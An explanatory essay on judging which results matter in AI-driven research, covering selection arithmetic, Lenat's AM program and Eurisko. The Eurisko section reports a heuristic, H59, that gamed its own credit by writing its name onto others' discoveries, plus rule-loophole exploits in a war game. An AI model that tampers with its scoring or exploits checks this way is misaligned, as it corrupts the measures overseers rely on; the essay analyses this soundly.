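# Judging which results matter when AI generates research at scale

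## What it means for a result to matter, and why choosing limits automated research

Automated research is the use of AI systems to propose ideas, write code, run experiments, prove theorems and write up the results. For most of the history of science these steps were slow and expensive, which filtered out some research, because few people will spend a year on a question that bores them. AI systems now finish many of these steps in hours, but people read about as fast as before. Deciding which results deserve to be read, checked or followed up has therefore become a separate problem.

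The change is far along at the companies that build AI. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, estimated that in August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development, up from 1% in March, and worked with people on more than 90% of it. Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work the company measured. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) also reports that about 30,000 AI agents (models that work through a task step by step, using tools) were active on the company's main internal platform at any one time. OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts in a single day in October.

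Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* describes carrying out research as needing almost no human time, though it still needs computing power. For now, people are still better than AI at choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends.

### Five properties that come apart

People who call a result "important" may have any of several properties in mind:

- It is true: the theorem follows, or the effect is really there.
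- It is new: nobody had established it before.
- It is interesting: it deserves attention, apart from whether it is true. Questions and conjectures can be interesting too.
- It is significant: it matters to a field, or to people at large, once they know it.
- It is worth pursuing: as an untested idea, it deserves the time and money that a test would take.

*Epistemic Standards for Participatory Technology Assessment* retells the philosopher Philip Kitcher's standard example of a true result that doesn't matter, a count of the pebbles on a beach. A careful count is true and new, but it generally adds nothing to what anyone needs to know. By contrast, the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers was worth working on even before it was acceptable, when most research favoured the theory that acid causes them. It turned out to be both true and significant.

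Interestingness is also distinct from significance. A curious pattern in the prime numbers can absorb a mathematician for a week and change nothing afterwards, while a dull table of side effects may change what doctors prescribe. Significance also changes over time. An explanation of why the sun rises in the east was once a major scientific result.

Understanding the ulcer case requires a distinction that the philosopher Larry Laudan drew in 1977. As *Scientific Promise* (2026) recounts it, scientists who accept a theory treat it as if it were true, while scientists who pursue a theory work on it, often when it is less worthy of belief than its rivals. *Rationally warranted promise* (2025) follows the philosopher Peter Achinstein in describing pursuit as stating an idea precisely, relating it to other hypotheses, drawing out its consequences and testing them, without any commitment to the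 idea being probable. *Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models* (2025) points out that if researchers pursued only what they already believed, they would always be working on the best-established theories.

An automated judge shouldn't rank proposals only by how likely they are to be right. Suppose two projects cost one unit each. The first has a 90% chance of a result worth 2 units, and the second has a 5% chance of a result worth 100. Their expected net values are 0.8 and 4, so the second is the better bet even though it has a 95% chance of failing. In real cases nobody knows the probability or the value, and *Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models* finds a worrying openness in how philosophers describe such assessments.

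### Judging an idea and proposing one

Research taste is skill at judging and proposing questions, methods and results that turn out to matter. Judging and proposing are different abilities. A judge needs a set of candidates and can do no better than the best of them, while a proposer has to find a candidate among possibilities that nobody has listed.

Judging is the much easier half to test. A judge model is a language model that scores or compares ideas or results. Researchers show it pairs of items and count how often it picks the one that a reference label marks as better. That share is its pairwise accuracy, and guessing gives 50%. If the label only records whether somebody selected an item, researchers usually use AUROC, the probability that the model scores a random selected item above a random unselected one; guessing gives 0.5. When developers use a judge's scores to train another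 model, they call the judge a reward model.

Testing how well a model proposes research steps still requires a judge to compare the proposals. Anthropic took 129 moments from its researchers' working sessions when the researcher had started on a detour, showed various Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked each for a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, then decided whether the model or the researcher had the better suggestion. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 won 64%. If the judging Claude's idea of "better" is sound, these results show newer models improving on the same test. They don't show that Claude has better taste than the researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments where the human choice had room for improvement.

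### The signals that stand in for importance

Nobody can observe significance when choosing, so people and programs use proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for importance. These differ in how long they take to become available and whose time or money they require.

| Signal | When it becomes available | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules (heuristics) | At once, even for an idea that nobody has tried | Almost nothing per item, after the labour of writing the rules |
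| Expert preference | Days to months after a proposal or draft exists | Hours of a specialist's time per item |
| Citations | A year or more after publication | Little to count; the cost is the wait |
| Later use in other proofs, products or treatments | Years, sometimes decades | The wait, plus the work of tracing the use |
| Results after execution (carrying the idea out in full) | When the project ends | The price of the whole project |

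Expert preference is the signal that science has relied on most, and it is under strain. Achim (2026) collects figures on this in *The Verification Bottleneck*. Submissions to the publisher Elsevier rose by about 20% in 2025, to more than 4.2 million, and those to Springer Nature rose by more than 30%. In one large submission system, researchers accepted 43% of review invitations in 2018 but only 22% in 2024. The rate fell because invitations more than doubled over that period, while the number accepted must have held steady or grown a little.

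Experts also respond to things other than the work, such as who wrote it. Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, cites an experiment in which referees read the same paper with different author information. When it carried only the name of a Nobel laureate, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% when it was anonymous and 65% when it carried only the name of a junior co-author.

A coherent manuscript used to be weak evidence that somebody had thought the work worth the effort. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) argues that this evidence gets weaker as drafting gets easier. Achim cites a finding that more sophisticated prose was associated with better odds of publication among papers written without AI, but with worse odds among papers written with its help.

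Citations accumulate too slowly to show which results matter in a fast-moving field. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) survey 1,250 papers, 74% of them from 2026, and warn that the citation counts are near zero and do not measure impact.

Executing an idea gives the most direct evidence about it but also costs the most. One AI safety project that Claude agents ran for Anthropic took 800 cumulative hours of agent time and about $18,000 in computing. That is affordable for one idea, but ten thousand at the same price would cost $180 million. Someone must then check the results. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports a randomised study of 103 teams that assessed whether published research could be reproduced. Teams of people alone performed at 94%, teams with AI assistance at 91% and AI-led teams at about 37%. The last figure will become outdated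 as models improve, since AI systems' scores on a benchmark of rerunning published work rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly 100% fifteen months later.

Formal proof checkers can establish quickly and with little effort whether a result is true, but not whether it is important. Chen and colleagues rank the signals that can replace human judgement, from formal verifiers at the top to a model's assessment of itself at the bottom. They note that this ranking addresses only half of the difficulty, and that the other half is choosing what deserves evaluation. Even a reliable checker can skew that choice. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) warns that automated selection may favour problems that are cheap to study, easy to measure or likely to give a positive result.

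### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose that AI systems produce 10,000 results and 1% of them matter. A filter passes 80% of the results that matter and 20% of the rest, for an AUROC of 0.80, which would count as respectable. It passes 80 of the 100 results that matter and 1,980 of the other 9,900. Of the 2,060 results that reach the reader, 80 matter, or 3.9%.

If the field has time to read 500 of them closely, readers would find 5 that matter by picking at random from the unfiltered pile and about 19 by picking from the filtered pile, so the filter is worth having. But if the AI systems produce 100,000 results of the same mix, the filter passes 20,600, of which 3.9% matter, and readers who still have time for only 500 still find about 19.

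A second filter with the same error rates would leave 460 results, 64 of which matter (14%), if its mistakes were independent of the first filter's. That assumption is doubtful if both filters are language models. Kuhle cites a study of more than 350 models which found that, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard.

The 1% in this illustration is invented, "matters" is treated as a yes-or-no property, and the error rates are assumed to stay the same however many results arrive. A judge that ranks results can also benefit from extra volume by selecting only the very top ones, which a pass-or-reject filter cannot do.

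How much it gains follows from a simple model. Give every idea a true value and a judge's score, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the two be jointly normal with correlation r. The judge orders a pair of ideas correctly when the difference in scores has the same sign as the difference in values, and for normal variables the probability of this is

pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

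An idea with score s has an expected value of r × s. The average top score among n ideas is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, which is 2.51 for n = 100. Picking the top-scored idea therefore gains an average of r times that maximum over picking at random. With 100 ideas, a judge with 60% accuracy (r = 0.31) gains 0.78 standard deviations, and one with 77% accuracy (r = 0.75) gains 1.88.

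| Pairwise accuracy | r | Gain from 4 ideas | Gain from 100 ideas | Gain from 10,000 ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.78 | 1.19 |
| 77% | 0.75 | 0.77 | 1.88 | 2.89 |

The better judge gets about as much out of four ideas as the weaker one gets out of a hundred. The weaker judge would need roughly a billion ideas to reach 1.88, because the expected maximum grows so slowly with n. If a proposer's ideas have mean value μ and standard deviation σ, the chosen idea is worth μ + σ × r × (expected maximum) on average, so better proposing helps by raising μ or σ, and better judging helps by raising r.

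This too is an illustration, and it rests on strong assumptions. It assumes the ideas are independent, but ideas from one model tend to resemble each other, which makes the effective n smaller. It assumes value is normally distributed, but in many fields a handful of results may account for most of the benefit. It also assumes r stays constant up to the top of the ranking. If a judge overrates some feature of an idea, stricter selection favors that feature more strongly, and the gain can be smaller than the formula predicts.

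### When cheap production helps and when it hurts

Economists have begun to model how readers respond as papers multiply. In Kuhle's model, a reader can ignore a paper, trust it unchecked or verify it. Using a correct paper is worth V, using a wrong one does damage D, and an author's reputation is the probability that the paper is correct. Checking is worthwhile only for authors with middling reputations. If V = 1, D = 2 and a check takes attention worth 0.4, readers ignore authors whose reputation is below 0.4, check those between 0.4 and 0.8 and trust those above 0.8. As writing gets easier, the number of papers grows while the hours for checking stay fixed. The attention each check takes therefore becomes more valuable, and the range of reputations worth checking narrows from both sides towards 2/3. Readers still verify the same number of papers, but the share they verify falls towards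 zero. The range widens again only if AI reduces the attention a check requires proportionally faster than it reduces the effort of writing.

Kuhle's readers check whether a result is correct. Its importance is probably harder to judge, because that depends on how the result will be used, which readers can't learn by checking it when it appears.

In Achim's model, reviewers also volunteer less time when they expect less from what they review, which can deepen the loss. But if editors in the model could observe quality directly, making research easier to produce would never reduce the amount of verified knowledge and might increase it. So the harm comes from easier production combined with a poor signal of quality.

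That condition helps to explain evidence that choosing is not much of a limit. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an eleven-week assessment of Anthropic by the independent evaluator METR. METR estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace, with a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic's essay argues that most progress in AI is incremental (scale something up, see what breaks, fix it), so automated labour speeds it up even if Claude never acquires good taste. Both points are serious, but much of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, where results are easy to check. They leave open how far the speedup extends to research whose value cannot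 be measured by automated tests.

People disagree about whether AI could take over the choosing as well. Tan (2025), in *The Mirage of Autonomous AI Scientists*, treats science as the allocation of limited time, attention and money, and argues that machines cannot take over these choices because importance depends on human values and a machine cannot be held accountable for the decision. Anthropic's essay suggests that taste may be another skill that AI systems lack for a while and then acquire. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because evidence can show whether a model is good at predicting which results a field will end up using. Which uses people ought to care about is a different kind of question, and even perfect citation predictions would not answer it.

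## AM, the 1976 program that rated its own mathematical concepts

In the mid-1970s Douglas Lenat, a doctoral student at Stanford, wrote AM, a program that chose which mathematics to develop. It defined concepts, collected examples of them, looked for patterns in the examples, and used its own ratings to decide what to work on next, without being given a theorem to prove or a problem to solve. Lenat (1976) claims that doing mathematical research well requires only good methods for proposing new concepts from existing ones and for deciding how interesting each concept is. AM was an early test of whether hand-written rules could do both.

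### How AM chose its next task

AM started with 115 concepts of the kind Lenat thought a four-year-old has, such as sets, lists, equality, joining two collections, and applying one operation after another. It had no numbers and no notion of proof. Each concept was a record with about 25 slots for things like its definition, examples and conjectures about it. Most slots started empty. The Worth slot held a number from 0 to 1000 for the concept's overall value, and Lenat set the first 115 of these by hand. He had planned to keep separate scores for a concept's beauty and usefulness, along with its age, lifespan and cost, but AM behaved much the same when he replaced them all with one number.

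About 250 heuristics did the rest, and they came in four kinds:

- Fillin rules find entries for an empty slot. One way to get examples of an operation, for instance, is to run it on random inputs.
- Check rules test those entries and repair them.
- Suggest rules propose new tasks, mainly for times when nothing on AM's list rates highly.
- Interest rules describe features that would make an example of a concept interesting.

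Lenat attached each rule to the most general concept it fitted, so a rule about operations applied to multiplication as soon as AM had defined multiplication.

AM kept its possible tasks on a list called the agenda. A task was an action on one slot of one concept, such as "fill in examples of primes". The rule that proposed a task also gave a reason for it and rated that reason from 0 to 1000. If several rules proposed the same task, it collected several reasons. With ratings R₁, R₂ and so on, the task's priority was

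priority = √(R₁² + R₂² + …)/1000 × (0.2 × Worth of the action + 0.3 × Worth of the slot + 0.5 × Worth of the concept),

where the first factor could not exceed 1. Lenat's worked example is the task of checking the examples of primes. The Worths are 100 for checking, 700 for the examples slot and 800 for primes, and four reasons have ratings of 200, 300, 200 and 500. The first factor is 0.648 and the second is 630, which gives a priority of 408. If primes had a Worth of 200, the priority would be only 214. If the strongest reason were absent, it would be 260.

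AM ran the task with the highest priority and allowed it about a tenth as many seconds as its priority score. Lenat describes the priority formula as an ad hoc guess that worked well enough to leave alone. In his view, only a few of its properties matter: a new reason should raise the priority, repeating a reason should add little or nothing, and tasks about worthier concepts should rank higher.

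The formula only combined existing ratings. Lenat wrote a small function into each rule to rate that rule's reasons. For example, one rule proposed loosening any test that things rarely pass. When AM compared 244 random pairs of lists, it found only two equal pairs. The rule rated its reason at three times the ratio of failures to successes, or 3 × 242/2 = 363. Loosening equality led AM to the idea of "same size", and from there to numbers. It represented each size as a bag (a collection that allows repeats and ignores order) of copies of the symbol T, so three was a bag of three Ts.

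### What the rules counted as interesting

Lenat summarises the qualities that his rules rewarded as symmetry, coincidence, usefulness, recency and a few others. Some of the rules were quite specific:

- If an operation produces outputs that have an order, the inputs that give the most extreme outputs are interesting.
- A collection is interesting if every pair of its members passes the same rarely passed test.
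- A composition of two operations is more interesting if its results are the same kind of thing as its inputs.
- A concept deserves more attention if AM keeps arriving at it by different routes. Multiplication turned up in four ways, which gave it a high Worth.

These rules use a concept's form and patterns in its examples. "Usefulness" meant that a concept appeared in many conjectures, and could not mean that it helped in proofs, because AM did not prove anything.

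AM also based a new concept's starting Worth partly on the Worths of the concepts it came from. Squaring, which AM defined as multiplying a number by itself, started with the same Worth as multiplication. When AM made a concept by looking at an operation's extreme cases, it set the starting Worth by averaging values that included the Worths of the operation and of the things it operated on.

AM had few ways to identify dull concepts. Lenat had planned a slot for features that make a concept boring, but dropped it because he could think of few such features, and because a concept with several of them at once looked unusual and therefore interesting. Instead, a dull concept's Worth declined slowly unless something raised it, and AM could delete the concept when memory ran out.

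### From divisors to unique factorisation

The best-known stretch of AM's work begins just after it defined the divisors of a number. Lenat edited the transcript of this stretch: he tidied the wording, translated some of AM's set-theoretic language into ordinary arithmetic, and cut tasks he thought were tangential.

AM first collected 26 examples, such as 6, whose divisors are 1, 2, 3 and 6. It then applied its rule about extreme cases and looked at numbers with very few divisors. It found no numbers without divisors, and only the number 1 had exactly one. It found 24 numbers with two divisors and 11 with three, such as 49, and all 11 were perfect squares. AM took their square roots, and every root had exactly two divisors. Conversely, squaring a number with two divisors gave a number with three.

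AM put the chance of a coincidence at less than 0.001 and raised its ratings of the concepts involved. Numbers with two divisors went from 100 to 600, numbers with three divisors from 200 to 700, and "divisors of" from 300 to 400. The user named the numbers with two divisors "primes" only after these changes. The pattern that raised their rating is a minor fact about primes, and AM had not yet found the reasons a mathematician would give for caring about them.

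Twelve tasks later, AM examined the reverse of multiplication, which lists every way to write a number as a product of numbers greater than 1. For 12 the list is 12, 2 × 6, 2 × 2 × 3 and 3 × 4. AM proposed 13 patterns from this one case and tested them on its 26 known examples. Two survived, one of which was that the list always contains a product made up only of primes. AM defined a new concept for these prime products, and in its next task it found that each number had exactly one. The numbers 0 and 1 were exceptions, so it amended the conjecture to say that every number greater than 1 is the product of a unique bag of primes. This is the fundamental theorem of arithmetic, which the user named the unique factorisation conjecture.

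AM added that the conjecture might be very useful. It also arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and predicted that it would be "cute but useless". Both predictions came from the same rule. AM had defined primes as extreme cases of "divisors of", and the rule was that conjectures linking such a concept to the operation behind it, or to a close relative of that operation, would probably be useful. Multiplication is closely related to "divisors of", whereas the addition in Goldbach's conjecture is not. Lenat considers both predictions correct. The rule is clever, but it relied on how AM had built the concepts in a conjecture, and two famous cases are little evidence of how well it would work on others.

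The names the user typed make the transcript much easier to admire, but they did not tell AM what to study. The user's algorithms helped AM more directly. AM could often define an operation but had no fast way to carry it out, and its own method for reversing multiplication was an exhaustive search. In the longer run that Lenat summarises task by task, the user supplied faster algorithms for square roots (task 137), for reversing multiplication (task 142) and for finding divisors (task 146). AM reached unique factorisation at task 181, using examples these algorithms produced. Lenat says that nobody steered AM towards its reported discoveries, and that a user who did steer it could make it two or three times as fast.

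### Lenat's count of winners and losers

A typical run took about an hour of computing time and left AM with about 300 concepts, 185 of them new. Lenat estimated that 25 of the new concepts (14%) were winners, 100 were acceptable and 60 (32%) were losers. The summarised run was unusually good, perhaps the best overall, and Lenat was judging the output of a program he had written.

Lenat reports that AM gave the average losing concept about 1.5 tasks and the average winning one about twice as many, and that the losers ended with far lower Worths. He concludes that AM judged its new concepts quite well. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a concept that gets more tasks has more chances to show a pattern, and patterns raise its Worth.

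AM also misjudged some concepts. It defined exponentiation, found no obvious properties, and dropped it. It spent time on the set of even primes, which has one member. It kept composing the operation "compose" with itself until Lenat added a rule against that kind of repetition. He counted two moments of great insight and about twenty times as many moments of "stupid misdirection".

Both insights began with concepts that Lenat thought were a waste of time. The first concerned numbers with more divisors than any smaller number, the opposite extreme from primes. Lenat was displeased that AM kept returning to them, but after AM found a regularity in their prime factors, he developed a small theory of them by hand. He later learned that the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had defined the same numbers in 1915. The second insight applied Goldbach's conjecture to geometry. Any angle up to 180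 degrees is within one degree of the sum of two angles whose sizes in degrees are prime numbers, counting 0 and 1 as primes.

These two cases are the best evidence that AM's ratings reflected more than Lenat's own preferences. In each, AM had followed general rules further than Lenat would have, and he came to agree that the result was worthwhile. But Lenat had to recognise which of AM's many odd concepts deserved a theory, and AM could not have developed the theory itself.

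### What happened when Lenat changed the selection

Lenat then changed how AM chose what to work on. He gives few figures, and he measured progress mostly by how long AM took to repeat discoveries from its normal runs.

The 115 starting Worths had ranged from 100 to 600. Lenat began by setting them all to 200, about their average. AM made mostly the same major discoveries in the same order, but each took roughly three times as long, and AM wandered between productive periods, especially early on. Many Worths ended up close to the values they had reached in the normal run, which showed that Lenat's rules could rebuild the ratings from the results. His starting ratings therefore saved time without determining what AM found.

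He next held those 115 Worths at 200 throughout the run. The delay still shrank as AM went on, because its later work concerned new concepts such as primes, whose Worths could still change. But when he froze the Worth of every concept, the delay grew over time to about a factor of five. In that run, AM worked in short bursts and then jumped to something unrelated. Worth had served as a lasting record of which concepts had been fruitful. Without it, AM stayed on a subject mainly because of "focus of attention", a bonus reason it gave to tasks resembling the one it had just finished.

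When AM chose at random among its top 20 tasks, major discoveries took only about three times as much computing time, partly because AM gave low-priority tasks so few seconds that failures wasted little time. The exact order of the top tasks therefore cannot have been a good guide to which would lead to a discovery. Observers were bothered more than this slowdown would suggest, because AM would drop a topic halfway through and return to it a dozen tasks later. That mattered to Lenat, who thought that a plausible sequence of actions was what made AM intelligent. The experiment showed that looking sensible to an observer is a different standard from finding good mathematics.

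In the harshest test, AM started with all Worths at 200, kept every task any rule had proposed, and picked among them at random. The agenda grew to about 500 tasks, most of the new concepts were of little value, and AM ran at least a hundred times slower. Selection evidently mattered a lot, but Lenat had changed three things at once, so the test doesn't show how much of the loss came from random choice alone. Together with the top-20 test, the result suggests that AM was good at separating promising tasks from hopeless ones but much worse at ranking the promising ones.

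Another test kept the reasons but ignored their ratings, so that a task's priority depended only on how many reasons it had. Lenat expected little to change, but tasks with several poor reasons rose to the top, and AM never chose some classes of task, such as checking examples, because they only had one or two reasons. Much of AM's judgement must have been in the ratings, which came from small functions Lenat had written one by one.

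The last of these tests removed one starting concept, equality. AM never rediscovered it and never reached numbers, because its way of reaching them was to loosen equality into "same size". It spent the run on different kinds of lists and sets and produced many boring results about them. All of its interest rules were still in place, but they could only pick the best of what AM could reach, and that depended on the starting concepts Lenat had chosen.

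The rules also worked outside arithmetic. Lenat added about twenty concepts from plane geometry, including points, lines, angles and triangles, but no new heuristics. AM arrived at congruent and similar triangles, and repeatedly at a relation between triangles that has no common name. Lenat still thought AM could not propose plausible geometric conjectures without some equivalent of a diagram.

### The critique and Lenat's reply

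In *AM*, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used the program as a case study in how AI researchers work. They complained that much of the field consisted of large, impressive-looking programs with unclear theoretical content, which gave other researchers no stable base to build on. They granted that AM performed impressively but found its techniques "somewhat obscure". Many of their questions were about whether the program matched its description. They asked how AM stored and ran its Suggest rules, how one rule could depend on what other rules had already tried, and what Lenat meant when he said that some rules were blended together in the code.

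Lenat conceded that parts of the thesis were sloppy and strongly agreed with the call for better reporting, though he wished the critics had picked somebody else's program. He insisted that AM chose its tasks in the simple way he had described and that the complications were all inside the rules. Several rules for the same job often shared one large block of code, so AM had about 150 rules when counted by block, rather than the 240 or so in the printed list. He said the obscure techniques were central to AM's success because they dealt with how it wrote and tested tiny programs.

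The reply answers most of the questions of detail, but the blended code leaves a serious gap. Lenat had admitted in the thesis that he could not easily trace what each heuristic contributed, because many were not separate pieces of the program. He also did no systematic tests of removing heuristics, so there is no measurement of how much the interest rules improved AM's choices. Ritchie (1991) observes in *Learning from am* that very little later research built on AM and that its behaviour was hard to replicate or extend. Anyone can now read the source files, which white-flame has put online in *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977*, although one of the files is much newer than the others.

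### Why small changes to the code gave good mathematics

Lenat himself, with John Seely Brown, gave the most damaging explanation of AM's success. *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (Lenat and Brown, 1983) attributes much of that success to how AM represented its concepts, each as a short program in the language Lisp. Lisp is so close to elementary mathematics that a small change to the program for one meaningful concept often yields the program for another.

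AM reached the idea of numbers through a small change to a short Lisp program. The program treats two lists as equal if their first elements are equal and the rest of the lists are equal, repeating the test on the rest until nothing is left. Without the condition on first elements, it tests only whether the lists have the same length, which is the idea behind counting. Similarly, adding a number to itself gives doubling, and multiplying it by itself gives squaring. In a language where these ideas took pages of code, small random changes would mostly produce nonsense.

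On this account, much of the credit belongs to how AM proposed concepts rather than how it judged them. If the candidates are good on average, even a poor judge will pick some good ones. Lenat and Brown go further and question "where the meaning really resides" in concepts that a program discovers. AM's record for primes contained a definition, some examples and a rating, while the reader supplied centuries of knowledge about why primes matter.

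The explanation still leaves some role for AM's ratings. When AM loosened equality, it produced "same size", a test for equal first elements, and several losers. It spent its next two tasks on "same size", and the second produced numbers. Lisp had made the idea easy to find, but AM used its ratings to choose it over the alternatives. The fully random run also suggests that the ratings mattered, because AM still had Lisp and all its rules for making concepts, yet it produced mostly losers and slowed down at least a hundredfold. Lenat could have settled how much the rules and the ratings each contributed by switching off only the ratings and counting the winners, but he didn't run that experiment.

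Within elementary arithmetic, AM's ratings could at least direct effort towards concepts that mathematicians value, provided that its starting concepts and language already made those concepts easy to reach. Lenat drew its interest rules from mathematics that had already turned out well, so they were, in his phrase, "compiled hindsight". They became less helpful as AM moved away from its starting point, because it had to judge facts about numbers with rules meant for objects of any kind and could not write good new rules for numbers. Lenat tried to make his next program, Eurisko, discover and rate heuristics themselves.

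## Eurisko, the program whose rules learned to claim credit

AM's new concepts got worse as it moved away from the ones it started with. After about 200 discoveries, the share that were good fell from 62.5% to less than 10%, according to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984). Lenat added some rules by hand, which helped slightly, and concluded that the program needed to improve its own rules. By 1976 he was working on Eurisko.

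Eurisko kept AM's basic cycle and added two rarer steps (Lenat, 1983, *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*). It could turn its experience into new heuristics and add new kinds of slots to the records that held its concepts.

### Rules that could change other rules

Eurisko stored each heuristic as a concept, in the same kind of record as a number or a weapon, so a rule that could examine, rate or modify concepts could do the same to rules. Lenat reports in *EURISKO* (1983) that small changes to rules usually produced nonsense at first, because each rule consisted mainly of two long blocks of Lisp code. AM had instead modified short programs in a language that happened to suit mathematics. Lenat split the blocks into many specialised slots, and as the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, far more of the altered rules were useful.

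Eurisko had used a rule called H12 many times, which triggered another rule for making it more general. H12 had a quick preliminary test with several conditions joined by "and", which Eurisko changed to "or". The new version passed this test much more often but was truly relevant no more often than the original. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, such as never replacing "and" with "or" in a rule's conditions. Most of these were likely to be too sweeping, so Eurisko gave each only some chance of being followed and kept detailed records of how they performed. The rule about "and" and "or" survived, along with a variant of one other.

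### Worth in the field and worth to the program

AM recorded a concept's value as a single number, its Worth. Eurisko used two numbers: Worth, the value of a thing in its own field, and MyWorth, the value to Eurisko of its record of that thing. MyWorth depended on how compact the record was, how little computing time it had wasted, and how often analogies with it or changes to it had proved useful.

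Lenat's example is the energy gun, a weapon in a space-war game. Its Worth and MyWorth both started at 500. Its Worth fell to 100 over dozens of simulated battles, because a ship could carry enough armour to be immune to energy guns, and ships that relied on them kept losing. Its MyWorth fell only to 400, after Eurisko spent some time comparing the gun with other weapons and gained little from it.

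Worth is closer to significance within a field, and MyWorth is closer to pursuit-worthiness. A program with only one number might stop studying a weapon because it loses battles, even if studying it is informative. For example, the energy gun cannot hit anything at long range, and Eurisko concluded from its losses that a weapon with this limitation is probably not worth having in large numbers. This conclusion rested on a mistake, because the real problem was armour and the battles had shown only which ships lost, not why. Lenat still considered the rule a good one.

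### How H59 reached a Worth of 999

H59 was one of the first heuristics that Eurisko wrote, and its Worth quickly climbed to 999, almost the maximum. Lenat examined it with some excitement but could not see why it was so good. He monitored it and eventually found that whenever Eurisko made a new conjecture with a high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

In Johnson's slightly different version, the rule looked through the new concepts for those with the highest Worth and wrote its own name in their MyCreator slots, which recorded who or what had made each concept. In both versions the rule contributed nothing to the discoveries.

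The trick worked because Eurisko gave rules credit for the discoveries recorded under their names, and the rules could write to those records. Suppose Eurisko makes 100 valuable conjectures, and an unusually good rule that doesn't tamper with the records is responsible for five of them. The records credit that rule with five discoveries and H59 with all 100, and H59's total rises as the other rules improve.

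Lenat found this kind of cheating particularly hard to prevent because the rules had full access to Eurisko's code and could have changed any safeguard he added. He finally set aside a small "meta-level" of protected code that the rest of the system could not modify.

A score is evidence of quality only if quality is what raises it. A system that can alter its judge can raise its score either by doing better work or by changing how the judge records the work, and the second may take much less effort. A program that tries many changes and keeps the ones that score well can find that shortcut without any intention to cheat, and a longer search gives it more chances. Other things being equal, Eurisko preferred to run rules with a higher Worth, so an inflated rating could also divert its effort. Lenat caught H59 by reading the rule and comparing what it did with its rating. Checking the score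 again would not have exposed it, because H59 had corrupted the score.

Protecting the code prevents direct tampering, but it doesn't ensure that the score measures the right thing. A model trained on a judge's scores can still learn to get high scores from a judge it cannot edit, so developers who train models this way still face that problem.

Lenat describes a second bug as even stranger. During an experiment that he calls "daring but ill-advised", Eurisko produced a heuristic stating that all machine-made heuristics were bad and should be removed. This heuristic was itself machine-made, and it happened to be one of the first that Eurisko deleted. If Eurisko had reached it last, the useful rules it had learned, including the one about "and" and "or", could already have been deleted. Only the order of deletion prevented this, as nothing in Lenat's account suggests that Eurisko identified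 the heuristic as a bad one.

### Fleets that had to win battles

Eurisko's best-known results came from Traveller, a game in which each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships. A ship had about 50 design parameters, and a fleet could have up to 100 ships. Lenat added 146 concepts by hand to describe the game, and Eurisko simulated battles that took between 2 and 30 minutes each.

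After a battle, Eurisko listed the differences between the two fleets and proposed several general rules, each of which would have favoured the winner. It checked these rules against its records of past battles. If more than one survived, it designed new fleets that each followed one of the rules and broke the others, and made them fight. When fleet A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, Eurisko kept all the rules involved at a lower Worth and tried a very different design.

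Lenat had started Eurisko with twenty large ships, each with one enormous gun. The game's designers had used a mathematical model to reach a similar design, and most of the tournament's entrants did too. Eurisko moved steadily towards smaller, slower, more heavily armoured ships with many small weapons. It also found a general rule that the best choice is usually nearly, but not quite, extreme. The final fleet had 96 ships.

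In a typical battle of the 1981 tournament, the first exchange of fire reduced Eurisko's fleet from 96 ships to 81 and its opponent's from about 20 to 15. Three exchanges later, Eurisko had 46 ships left and its opponent had 1. Eurisko's second opponent did some calculations and resigned without firing, and later opponents resigned within two rounds. Lenat won the tournament although neither he nor anyone else connected with the program had played the game before.

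The organisers changed the rules for 1982, which made many of the old designs illegal or useless. The "nearly extreme" rule still helped, and Eurisko won again with a fleet that was mostly fast and unarmoured. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers then asked him not to return. Some players have since questioned whether the printed rules allowed all the tactics he described, but they have not disputed that he won.

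H59's trick would not have helped in the tournament, because an entry in Eurisko's records could not sink an opponent's ship. But an outside test can have weaknesses too, and Eurisko found several. Under the game's rules, a hit on the crew reduced its number to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship. Lenat says that most of what the program found concerned the fine structure of the rules and had little to do with real naval design. That didn't matter to him, because he wanted to win the tournament, but it would be a serious problem for a navy that used the same simulator to choose real ships.

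### Chips, code and mathematics

Lenat also applied Eurisko to three-dimensional microchips, with advice from James Gibbons, a Stanford professor of chip technology. Eurisko generated a device, worked out its output for each input, tried to match that to a known function, and rated the result. It favoured devices that did a known job with fewer parts, less space or less power. One device computed the logical functions NAND and OR at once, with only seven small regions of material.

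About one in 500 plausible devices was interesting. A filter that passed 80% of the interesting devices and 20% of the rest would still leave a person about 126 to review for each interesting one. The low rate was workable because Eurisko could calculate what a device did, although its chip searches took roughly ten times as long as the thousand-odd hours it spent on fleets. The calculation did not show whether a device was practical. Johnson mentions, for example, a new memory cell whose most efficient form would sit on the surface of a Möbius strip, a one-sided band with a half-twist.

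Running time provided a similar test for computer programs. Eurisko had two Lisp functions for comparing things, a fast strict one and a slower general one. A heuristic suggested trying the fast one first. To Lenat's surprise, this made the general function faster, which exposed a small bug in that version of Lisp. When Eurisko replaced the slow function with the fast one throughout its own code, most of the changes introduced bugs, but occasionally one was an improvement.

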